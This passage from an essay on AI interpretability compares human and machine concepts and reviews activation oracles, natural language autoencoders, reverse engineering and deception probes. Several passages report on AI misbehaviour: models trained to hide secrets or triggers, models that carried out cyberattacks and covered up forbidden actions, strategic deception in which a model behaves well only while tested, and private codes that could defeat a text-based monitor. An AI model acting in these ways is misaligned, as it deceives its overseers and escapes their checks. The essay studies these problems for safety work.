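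In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) studied how to close the gap. They asked 473 people to choose the odd one out of three pictures, using several kinds of triplet. When the pictures came from broadly different categories, ordinary vision models matched the majority human choice only 36 to 57% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. One model placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds, although people would group them with other animals.

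The researchers closed much of the gap in three steps:

1. They adjusted a large vision model until its similarities matched existing human judgements about 1,854 objects.
2. They used this "teacher" to label a much larger set of image triplets automatically.
3. They trained other vision models to reproduce the teacher's similarities.

The retrained models matched the majority on 66 to 69% of the broad triplets, more often than individual people did (62%). On fine distinctions within a category they reached 59 to 63%, below the human 66%. Scale alone had not produced this improvement, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more general model from Google, did about as well as the better vision models had before retraining, or slightly better. But the retraining needed a fairly modest amount of human data, so this kind of mismatch may be easy to fix once someone has measured it.

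A later experiment suggests that models that start out closer to people don't necessarily remain closer after further training. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) describes training models that handle both images and text to make human-like similarity judgements. The larger models were closer to people before this training, but afterwards the models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters scored about 57%, 57% and 56%. The researchers attribute this to the training data, which gave only one main reason for each judgement, and predict that richer data would allow higher scores.

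### Clearer concepts, then stranger ones

Concepts might also converge for a while and then diverge. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, attributed this idea to Chris Olah in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), but warned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. In this view, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use confused versions instead. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer. Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until models reached about human level, after which their concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien. Hubinger thought models might then become harder to understand only for people working unaided, and that people with AI assistance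 might continue to understand more.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth describes a more pessimistic view, which he contrasts with his own, that AI systems' concepts keep getting more alien as the systems become more powerful. On that view, even a system that cared about "humans" would mean something by the word that we wouldn't recognise.

Olah's conjecture is hard to test because models don't reach human level at everything at once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study of easy questions by researchers at Google, makes this point. AI systems have reached gold-medal standard at the world finals of a university programming contest and contributed to formally verified work in advanced mathematics, but they still make mistakes that few people would. If the conjecture is right, the same model could have confused concepts in one area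 and alien ones in another.

### Adversarial inputs and superhuman skill

Hewitt and colleagues think the gap between human and machine concepts will not close, for two reasons. First, there will probably continue to be adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a model to fail for no good reason that people can see. In some cases a single meaningless word in a prompt drastically changes the response. Second, machines are becoming superhuman, which by definition means they can do things people don't yet know how to do.

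Strange errors are weak evidence of strange concepts, since a model might have the right concept and apply it unreliably. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that this happens often. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants, and kept only those that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, they got an average of 86% of the groups right. A model that lacked the concept a group depended on should have failed most of the group, but failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others.

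Other results in the study look more like a real difference between people and machines. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped little. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its reliability on vision questions only from 67 to 70%, but from 55 to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic ones. People and models also tended to do badly on different kinds of question (the correlation between their accuracies was −0.64). Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, while models almost always solved it. Because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had failed, these figures don't measure how common such errors are in general.

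Models sometimes share their errors, too. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but this may be unusual. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes 518 image questions that at least 85% of participants answered correctly. All eleven strong models it tested solved 261 of them, and nine or more models failed only two. These results show little sign of a large blind spot that all models share. Training on human judgements also removes some errors. Muttenthaler and colleagues' retraining raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify.

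Superhuman skill alone doesn't show that a machine has concepts humans lack. The skill may come largely from computation, as with AlphaGo's move 37. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person without any new concept of number. Strong systems can also contain familiar concepts, and researchers have found correlates of human concepts such as king safety inside chess engines. People can check a machine's formally verified proof step by step, even if none of them could have found it. But the proof may not reveal what guided the machine's search, so superhuman skill doesn't rule out new concepts either.

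Hewitt and colleagues' argument is stronger if we separate the two sides of Kim's diagram. Training on more human data can shrink H−M, the concepts that only people have, because it gives machines more chances to learn them. It doesn't teach people the concepts in M−H, which only machines have. The comparisons with people can't show whether M−H is shrinking, because they test whether a model reproduces human judgements and don't detect any further distinctions it makes.

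The natural abstraction hypothesis suggests a limit on M−H, since it implies that machines and people should mostly find the same useful summaries, though not necessarily at the same time. Entropy is a very useful summary of a physical system, but nobody had the concept until the nineteenth century. A machine could likewise find a natural concept before people do, and they would still have to learn it.

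## The view that existing language is enough

The physicist Rudolf Clausius defined entropy in terms his readers already knew, heat and temperature, and worked with the quantity for about ten years before he named it in 1865. The concepts in M−H might also be explainable in ordinary words, even if they are new to us and each takes a page to describe. If so, interpretability needs good translators more than new vocabulary.

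### The case for translation

A language can describe a concept it has no word for. English has no word for *jeong*, but Kim explained it in English. Mathematicians define new objects in terms of older ones. Anyone who coins a word for a machine concept has to define it, and if the definition succeeds, people understand the concept before they use the word. Hewitt and colleagues, who reject this position, sum it up as "We can't understand what we can't describe."

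The case is stronger for language models than for a chess engine such as AlphaZero, because language models learned mostly from human text and have to turn whatever they compute into words.

Hardly anyone could pick a stranger out of a crowd from a written description of their face, however long, but a photograph would be enough. If some machine concepts are like faces, people might learn them from examples but not from text. A defender of existing language could answer that "whatever these examples have in common" is also an English description. Every concept would then have a description, but people could not understand some of them just by reading it.

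### Labels for single features

The first automatic translators described one part of a network at a time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how, in 2023, OpenAI researchers automated the labelling of individual neurons in the language model GPT-2. They gave a model the passages that activated a neuron most strongly, and the model wrote a label for what the passages had in common. The researchers then scored the label by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on other text. Later work applied the procedure to the features of sparse autoencoders.

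Suppose a feature activates on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". The label "bad news" might predict its activity well, but so might "customer service emails", if most of the apologies in the test text come from those. The OpenAI researchers acknowledged that a label can score well even if it describes only something correlated with what the neuron does. A label with a high score may therefore fail on different text. Readers also have to work out for themselves what it means when many features are active at once.

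### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" The oracle starts as a copy of the target model, the one under study. A researcher runs the target on some text and records its activations. The researcher then gives the oracle a prompt containing a question and one placeholder for each recorded activation. After the oracle's second layer, the method takes the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder and adds the recorded activation v, rescaled to the same length:

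h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 10), rescaling it to that length gives (0, 5), and adding this to h gives (3, 9). The oracle's remaining layers process (3, 9) like any other activation, and the oracle answers in ordinary text.

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples, in which the oracle had to answer questions about instructions that had shaped an assistant's replies, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations.

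They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to conceal information. In one test, based on the game Taboo, the target model gives hints about a secret word but never writes it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. When the target was following a hidden, encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. In another test, the target models had learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the oracle received activations only from "My name is" and the person's name. For three open models, the oracles got about 14% of the facts right, up from about 5% without oracle training. The target models themselves answered over 80% correctly when asked directly.

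These harder tests matter because an oracle can pass easier ones without revealing anything about the model. An activation often holds enough information to recover much of the text that produced it, so an oracle could reconstruct the text and answer from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a model reading only the input text matched or beat such methods at extracting facts. Reconstructing the input can't explain the oracles' successes with the secret words and fictional biographies, because those were not in the input.

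Oracles also answer when they lack the information to, because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also identifies vagueness as a fault, and proposes better training conversations and activations from several layers as partial remedies. Rewording a question can change an oracle's accuracy, and the oracle can use the question itself to make a plausible guess.

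### From activation to text and back

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* don't need questions with known answers. The company's announcement explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. But a second model can try to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and researchers can measure how close the result is to the original.

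Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the system, or NLA for short. It works in three steps:

1. A copy of the target model, the verbalizer, receives one activation, from one layer at one token, in place of a word's embedding. It writes four or five short passages describing the activation.
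2. A second copy, the reconstructor, which has only the target's earlier layers, reads this text and produces a list of numbers. It is trying to recover the activation, not the original prompt or the target's answer.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that brings the reconstruction closer to the original, measured by squared distance. It also penalizes the verbalizer for drifting too far from its initial writing style.

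The initial style comes from Claude Opus 4.5. Before the main training, that model wrote summaries of text snippets, imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Both halves of the NLA were first trained on these summaries. The main reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments without this first step of training, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving.

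Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

Both errors are average squared distances. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the NLA's error is 0.2, the FVE is 0.75. Their NLAs typically started at an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after training.

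In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words throughout the text, then turned the original and edited versions back into activations. They steered the model with the difference between the two. About half the time, the new line rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". The text evidently described something that affected the model's choice of rhyme.

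NLAs have also helped with practical investigations. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages, and the NLA's text suggested that the model took the users for non-native speakers. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated responses. In another experiment, automated investigators with an NLA worked out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did, even without access to its training data. Investigators with sparse autoencoders did not reliably do better than those without them.

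Some of the best evidence for translation comes from Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge the age of blog authors, the period of books and the native language of essay writers. For almost every wording of the question, it did better when it read an NLA's descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the document itself. The model had information that it couldn't report when asked, and the NLA put it into plain English. (The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better still from the documents alone.)

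### How far readers can trust the text

The descriptions contain much invented detail. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They found that between 76 and 93% of the assertions in the NLAs' text were unsupported or contradicted by the passage the model had read. For example, one passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an NLA gave it as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

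Yet a reader who saw only the descriptions could pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The NLA had identified that the passage was about somebody's real name, and even some of the letters, but not the name itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but in Lek and colleagues' reruns on three open models, it rose as reconstruction improved.

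Šekrst and Geld explain why better reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate description. Suppose a description reads "this state fires on words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. A safety researcher wants to know about the second half, but its reward depends only on how it affects the reconstruction, so a false account of the model's purpose could earn the same reward. Steering, as in the rhyme experiment, is a separate way to check the description.

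Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a related point. Suppose the verbalizer V wrote "mouse" wherever it now writes "rabbit" and the reverse, and the reconstructor R swapped the words back before reading. Call the swap σ and its reversal σ⁻¹. The whole system then computes

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

so every reconstruction is exactly as good as before, although people would now read about the wrong animal. No reconstruction score, however high, can rule this out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did look for private codes, by paraphrasing the text or translating it into French, and found that reconstruction suffered only slightly. That makes a large hidden code unlikely, but it doesn't show that the claims are true.

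Denamganaï also tested what a reader can learn from the text. Given descriptions of activations from real conversations, automated readers were fairly good at telling which conversation a summary belonged to. They were much worse at distinguishing a true summary from versions with one or two altered claims. On a scale where 0% means the description was no help and 100% means a perfect ranking, a language model reading the NLA's text scored 12% for one target model and about 25% for the other. The same reader scored 92 to 100% with the transcript.

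One possible remedy is to reward a translator for what readers can do with its text. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* suggests training AI assistants to make claims about a model that people can test, and explicitly rewarding the assistants for how well people then perform. Bazzani and Mossing tried something simpler. In a short final phase of training, they rewarded true claims about the input and penalized false ones, which improved accuracy substantially. When they did this throughout training, however, the text became vague and full of hedges.

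### What the text fails to recover

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained. That remainder could contain machine concepts that have no words, but it could also come from a poor translator or be noise that the model doesn't use.

Poor translation certainly accounts for some of the missing share. It fell from 60 or 70% to between 20 and 40% during training, while the NLAs' English vocabulary stayed the same, so more can be put into words than the first versions managed. In another of Denamganaï's tests, a hint in the prompt sometimes caused a model's answer. A probe could detect this in the activation, but the NLA's text never mentioned the hint. The translator failed even though English has the words to say "the hint caused the answer".

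Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why an NLA's description of an activation may leave information out. The information may not be in the activation. It may be there, but describing it doesn't improve the reconstruction enough to be worth the space. Or describing it would be rewarded, but the NLA has not yet learned to do so. They found that descriptions of mathematical techniques became less useful late in training even as reconstruction improved, which fits the second reason.

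Lek and colleagues show that useful information can earn no reward at all. Imagine that an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The text "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But the average of east and west is zero, just like the average of all four directions, so the reconstructor can't improve its best guess. With activations of length 1, the smallest average error for a given text is

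2 − 2|μ|

where μ is the average of the activations that the text leaves possible. Here it is 2 with or without the text. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy version of the activation as well, so that ruling out the wrong directions helps. It kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth of invented claims.

Noise could explain more of the gap, because variance measures how much activations differ, not how much the differences matter. *ScopeSAE* (2026) studied a sparse autoencoder and found that the part lost in reconstruction lay mostly at right angles to the direction that affected the model's prediction, and that removing it improved the predictions. By contrast, GPT-4 predicted text much worse from the reconstructions of the autoencoder described earlier. The size of the missing part alone therefore doesn't show whether it matters to the model's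 predictions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that some information may be "unverbalizable". Their example is a model with a hidden trigger that it can't report, although other methods can detect it. But the trigger might be an ordinary phrase, so the example needn't involve a concept without words. Better evidence would be a pattern that affects the model's behaviour, recurs across many inputs, and can't be put into words by improved translators or by people who have studied examples of it. A gap in FVE is a reason to look for such a pattern, but it isn't evidence that one exists. A high FVE wouldn't rule one out either, because words can identify an activation without explaining it.

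### "House" and "houseboat"

Hewitt and colleagues don't deny that such descriptions are possible, but reply that many could be too long to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical. But most of those descriptions concern a single moment in a single text, so it would not be worth coining a word for each.

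It is less clear whether descriptions combine badly. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave NLAs activations built by analogy arithmetic, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The NLAs' descriptions mostly named the target (in this example, "queen") and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. Ordinary language can therefore describe at least some combinations, though these were combinations of human concepts. "Houseboat" is itself a new name made of two old words, which tell a newcomer roughly what to expect.

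Technical fields usually describe a phenomenon in existing words before coining a term for it, as Clausius did. In an example from the NLA paper, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote the same wrong answer, such as 48, repeatedly, although its own calculations kept giving 24. Anthropic's researchers called this "answer thrashing", a name that would mean little to someone who had not heard the description.

If people can describe a concept, researchers should translate it into existing language before coining a word for it, because translation shows which descriptions recur and would be worth shortening to a word. This order is harder to defend when a machine concept keeps turning up and affects behaviour, but no one can yet describe it. Researchers might have to name such a concept first, as doctors do with a syndrome whose cause they don't yet know.

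## The view that interpretability should reverse-engineer mechanisms

Even a true description of an activation doesn't explain how the model computed it or what later layers do with it. Researchers who want to reverse-engineer networks think these questions matter most. They want to find a network's parts and the causal steps between them, so that claims about its behaviour rest on the mechanism and not on the model's output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the goal as "a granular, causal understanding", expressed in algorithms and concepts that people can follow.

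A model that explains its own answer may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the answer. Behavioural tests are more objective but cover only the situations someone thought to try. An accurate account of the model's mechanisms could avoid both problems. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who hoped that reverse engineering would explain known safety problems, reveal new ones and perhaps anticipate problems in models nobody has built yet.

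Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three stages, in which researchers decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and then validate the descriptions. They think this is necessary partly because AI systems may not represent things as people do. Hewitt and colleagues start from the same difference in representation and conclude that people need new words.

### One mechanism, step by step

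Given the text "Marta Kowal phoned. Later Marta", a language model will probably continue with "Kowal", even if it never saw that name in training. This is the same pattern as continuing "ABABA" with "B", and its mechanism is one of the best understood in any language model.

It depends on attention heads, the components that copy information from one position in a text to another. At each position, a head computes a list of numbers called a query. It also computes a list called a key for that position and every earlier one. Multiplying the query and a key entry by entry and adding up gives a score, and the head copies most from the positions with the highest scores. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

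1. The previous-token head copies information about each token to the position just after it. The activation at "Kowal" now records that this token is "Kowal" and that the one before it was "Marta".
2. In a later layer, the induction head makes its query from the current token, the second "Marta". It makes its keys from the information about previous tokens, so the query matches the key at "Kowal".
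3. The induction head copies "Kowal" from there to the end of the text, which raises the score of "Kowal" as the next token.

The share that a head copies from position i depends on its score sᵢ compared with all the scores:

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

If each word and the full stop count as one token, there are six positions. Suppose the query and the key at "Kowal" are both (2, 0), which gives a score of 4, and the other five positions score 0. The share for "Kowal" is then e⁴/(e⁴ + 5) = 54.6/59.6, or about 92%.

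This explanation makes two predictions that a casual observer wouldn't. First, the model should do just as well with a repeated string of random tokens as with a repeated name. Someone who saw only the output might guess that the model keeps track of people's names, which wouldn't help with random tokens. Second, if researchers disable the previous-token head, the induction head should stop finding the match, even though it is itself intact. Experiments on small models have confirmed both predictions.

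Elhage and colleagues coined the term "induction head" because no existing word meant "a head that finds what followed the current token last time and copies it". The term has been useful, and *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, a different type of language model. "Induction head" is the sort of reusable, medium-sized term that Hewitt and colleagues want.

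This only partly supports their position, though, because "induction head" names a component and they mainly want names for concepts. Researchers could describe the component fully in ordinary English before they named it, and no model had to learn the word. The name can also mislead, because "induction" usually means inferring a general rule from particular cases, while the head in this example only looks something up and copies it.

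### Labels still come from people

The induction head is easy to describe because it only has to detect that two tokens are the same. A mechanism for flattering a user would involve features for things like the user's mood or opinions, and researchers would have to label each feature with what it stands for. If a label is wrong, every step of the explanation that uses it is wrong too, even if the researchers have traced all the connections correctly.

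Knowing what a part causes does not always reveal what it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, a 2016 paper in which Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated chip that ran old video games. Removing certain transistors stopped only Donkey Kong from running. These transistors carried out some simple operation that the other games happened not to need, so calling them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading.

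Automatic tools don't remove the human contribution either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are directions and that few of them are active at once. The first assumption may not hold for how a model represents the days of the week, for example. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't think researchers can avoid such assumptions, since the explanations are for people. They recommend paying more attention to what makes an explanation accessible to different people.

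In reverse engineering, the vocabulary problem arises at the second of Sharkey and colleagues' stages, when someone has to describe the parts. Reverse engineering does let researchers check a label against what the feature does in the rest of the network, which they can't do by looking only at the inputs that activate it. Even a label that passes this check may consist of just a number and a paragraph of description.

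### Whether anyone could understand the finished account

A complete and correct account of a model would be of little use if nobody could understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address this problem with the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand all or most of what matters to a model's behaviour. They call it a precondition for the success of mechanistic interpretability, and they think researchers in the field should consider working on something else if even its weak version is disproved.

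They model the conjecture on the idea that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps, similarly, any mind above some threshold can understand any other mind of the same class. But a patient person with a pencil could also simulate a neural network, one multiplication at a time, and learn nothing about why it works. The analogy makes it plausible that people could follow every step, but leaves open whether they could understand the whole, which is what the conjecture is about.

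Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "most" behaviour in the weak version might mean most of the variance. But the small remainder could be what matters for safety, if it includes how a model acts in a rare and dangerous situation. Successes such as the induction head are encouraging but not a representative sample of mechanisms, because researchers mostly publish the ones they managed to understand.

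If the conjecture is true, the benefits go well beyond safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that any machine knowledge could then become human knowledge, which is also what Kim hopes a shared language will achieve. Reverse engineers and advocates of new words therefore make much the same assumption about M−H, that people can learn it, but they differ on whether people will do so by studying mechanisms or by learning to use new words.

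### The worm's nervous system

Hewitt and colleagues have two main replies to the reverse engineers. One is that an exhaustive map of a model's features and circuits would not amount to understanding. They also doubt that researchers could make such a map for a large model. They cite the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped the connections between all of its few hundred neurons but still can't satisfactorily explain how the worm works.

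The comparison has two weaknesses. A connectome, or map of connections, mostly shows which neurons are linked. It doesn't show what each neuron does, while reverse engineers, as Hewitt and colleagues describe them, want a map of features "along with their function". Worms are also much harder to experiment on than neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi emphasise that researchers can measure every activation in a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any part at any moment.

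But that also supports Hewitt and colleagues' view, because researchers can already look up the exact strength of every connection in a model and still don't understand it. The worm shows that a wiring diagram isn't enough, but it doesn't show whether adding a correct description of every part would be.

Their other reply is that no level of detail is privileged. A researcher could describe a network by its layers, circuits, individual units, code, silicon chips or even atoms. Everyone agrees that describing it by its atoms would be absurd, so leaving out detail is often an advantage. They also call reverse engineering a "one way street" because it looks for human concepts in machines but gives people no way to pass their own concepts on to machines. It also picks out components without regard to what people can learn.

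The complaint about the one-way street is fair if the goal is communication, but it matters less to a researcher who only wants to know whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones. The two sides disagree less about levels of detail than they seem to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best level depends on the task, since a guarantee about a model in a critical system requires more precision than a crude adjustment does. They also admit that low-level explanations may be hard to turn into higher-level ones. Hewitt and colleagues' argument therefore works against someone who wants as little abstraction as possible, but most reverse engineers can accept it.

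### How to test an abstraction

The reverse engineers add that, once someone has chosen a level, an explanation at that level is either right or wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's.

Suppose a model correctly adds three numbers, a + b + c. One researcher thinks it adds a and b first, stores the subtotal in a group of neurons, and then adds c. Another thinks the group stores b + c. Both explanations fit every answer the model gives, so the researchers can't tell which is right by checking its answers. But they can run the model on 1, 2, 3 and again on 4, 5, 7, then copy the group's activations from the second run into the first. The first run should now give 9 + 3 = 12 if the group stores a + b, or 1 + 12 = 13 if it stores b + c.

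The word "subtotal" can pass or fail this test even though it leaves out nearly everything about the network, including how many neurons are involved and what their weights are. So can a new word such as good_M. Hewitt and colleagues would accept good_M if people could use it to get better answers, but if it is also meant to explain why the model prefers an answer, it needs a causal test like this one.

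Such tests can go wrong too. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the many spots they compared. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that their own field has the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Kim and her colleagues had found the same fault in saliency maps years earlier.

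In the addition example, a researcher who tried thousands of groups of neurons might well find one that passed a few swap tests by chance. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against explicit alternatives. They also stress that the evidence may not single out one explanation. A causal test needs controls, but it is still the best answer the reverse engineers have to Hewitt and colleagues.

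### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

During this debate, two leading teams changed their aims. The first was Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering and would work directly on problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) go well.

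They gave several reasons. More capable models had made it possible to answer new questions. They were disappointed by the progress their team and others had made towards the ambitious goal. And most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered, that of large models acting in complex environments and reasoning at length.

Nanda and colleagues also worried about fooling themselves. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged progress largely by how accurately these reconstructed a model's activations using only a few features at a time. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a smaller error meant if it wasn't zero. They learned more from practical tasks. For instance, they had expected a probe built on a few sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it generally didn't.

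The team now checks its work against "proxy tasks", which have a measurable result and stand in for a real goal. One such task is to work out the hidden goal of a model that researchers have trained to have one. The team starts with the simplest method that might work, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and tries something more complicated only when that fails.

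Nanda and colleagues still use the field's tools and still recommend curiosity-driven research, within a time limit and with a proxy task at the end. They don't say that others should abandon reverse engineering, and they can't rule out that it would work with more time and money. Rob Wiblin was blunter when he introduced an interview with Nanda, saying that the most ambitious vision "is probably dead". One commenter on the post objected to judging research by its expected uses, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their work.

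### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main long-term project had been to fully understand models' mechanisms by splitting them into components and describing how the components interact. The team now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, but it has kept some basic science, including work describing what models do at several levels of abstraction.

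Lindsey stresses urgency more than Nanda and colleagues did. Models have carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do, and investigators need to know what led them to do so. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

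That is a reason to look inside models more, and a complete account of their mechanisms would be very welcome. But such an account has proved difficult to produce. Tools that turn activations into text have progressed faster, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

### The remaining optimists

Some researchers still want a complete account of the mechanisms inside models. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao rejects claims that this project is dead. He argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to tell what a model is really doing, and that researchers keep finding simpler circuits that are also rigorously faithful.

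One way to find mechanisms is to train models that are easier to reverse-engineer. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes models with most of their connections missing. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the same mark that opened it, these models contain small, understandable circuits that can do the task without the rest of the network. OpenAI calls this work "a very ambitious bet" and expects that extending it to its most powerful models will take much more work.

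Neurons in ordinary models may also mix unrelated concepts less than people thought. Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on some of the earliest circuits and is now at the company Goodfire, thinks he and others misread the evidence for such mixing. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. In about 90% of cases a neuron's response had one main job, in about 7% it had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model. He calls his conclusion a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

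If Cammarata is right, Nanda and colleagues may have given up too early. But his examples also show why clean neurons would still need names. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. These groupings make sense once Cammarata explains how they came about. But no English word covers exactly what either neuron responds to, and "the Titanic neuron" is the kind of label Hewitt and colleagues warn about.

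### Who gains from the change of aim

The two changes of aim support part of Hewitt and colleagues' argument. They had predicted that an exhaustive account would not scale to large models, and both teams found it too slow or too difficult for the models that matter now. Anthropic's interest in several levels of abstraction also fits Hewitt and colleagues' view that an exact record isn't the same as understanding.

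Google DeepMind's team mostly uses simple tools to answer specific safety questions, and Anthropic has invested in monitoring and in translation into ordinary English. Neither has turned to inventing words. For now, these choices favor the views that existing language is enough and that the aim is to detect deception. Researchers can also give up on a full account because time is short, as Lindsey partly does, without thinking it was the wrong goal.

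Nanda and colleagues' finding that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering things nobody had expected is more favourable to the vocabulary view, because such discovery is the first step towards naming a concept in M−H. Simpler methods did as well or better when the team tested sparse autoencoders as probes, but those tests concerned properties that researchers already knew they wanted to detect. A new word would still have to meet the team's rule of trying the simplest method first, so nobody would train one into a model until an ordinary prompt had failed.

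## The view that interpretability should detect deception

People can ask a model what it means by a word or why it gave an answer, but this only works if the model answers honestly. Some researchers therefore think people should first use access to a model's internals to detect whether it is misleading its overseers.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. For example, a model might behave well in safety tests so that its developers release it, and then act differently. The paper leaves out habits such as flattery, even though flattery can mislead people. Developers can measure flattery in a model's answers and train the model to flatter less. A model that deceives strategically might recognise that it is being tested and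 behave well during the test, so its answers could look just like an honest model's.

Methods that depend on the model's good faith would then fail when people need them most. But the model's activations might still differ when it deceives, and a probe could detect the difference. Probes also need little extra compute, because they reuse activations the model computes anyway. Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggests using them as a first layer of monitoring, with more demanding checks for the cases they flag.

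### Probes for strategic deception

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested whether a simple probe could detect strategic deception. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute. The method has three steps:

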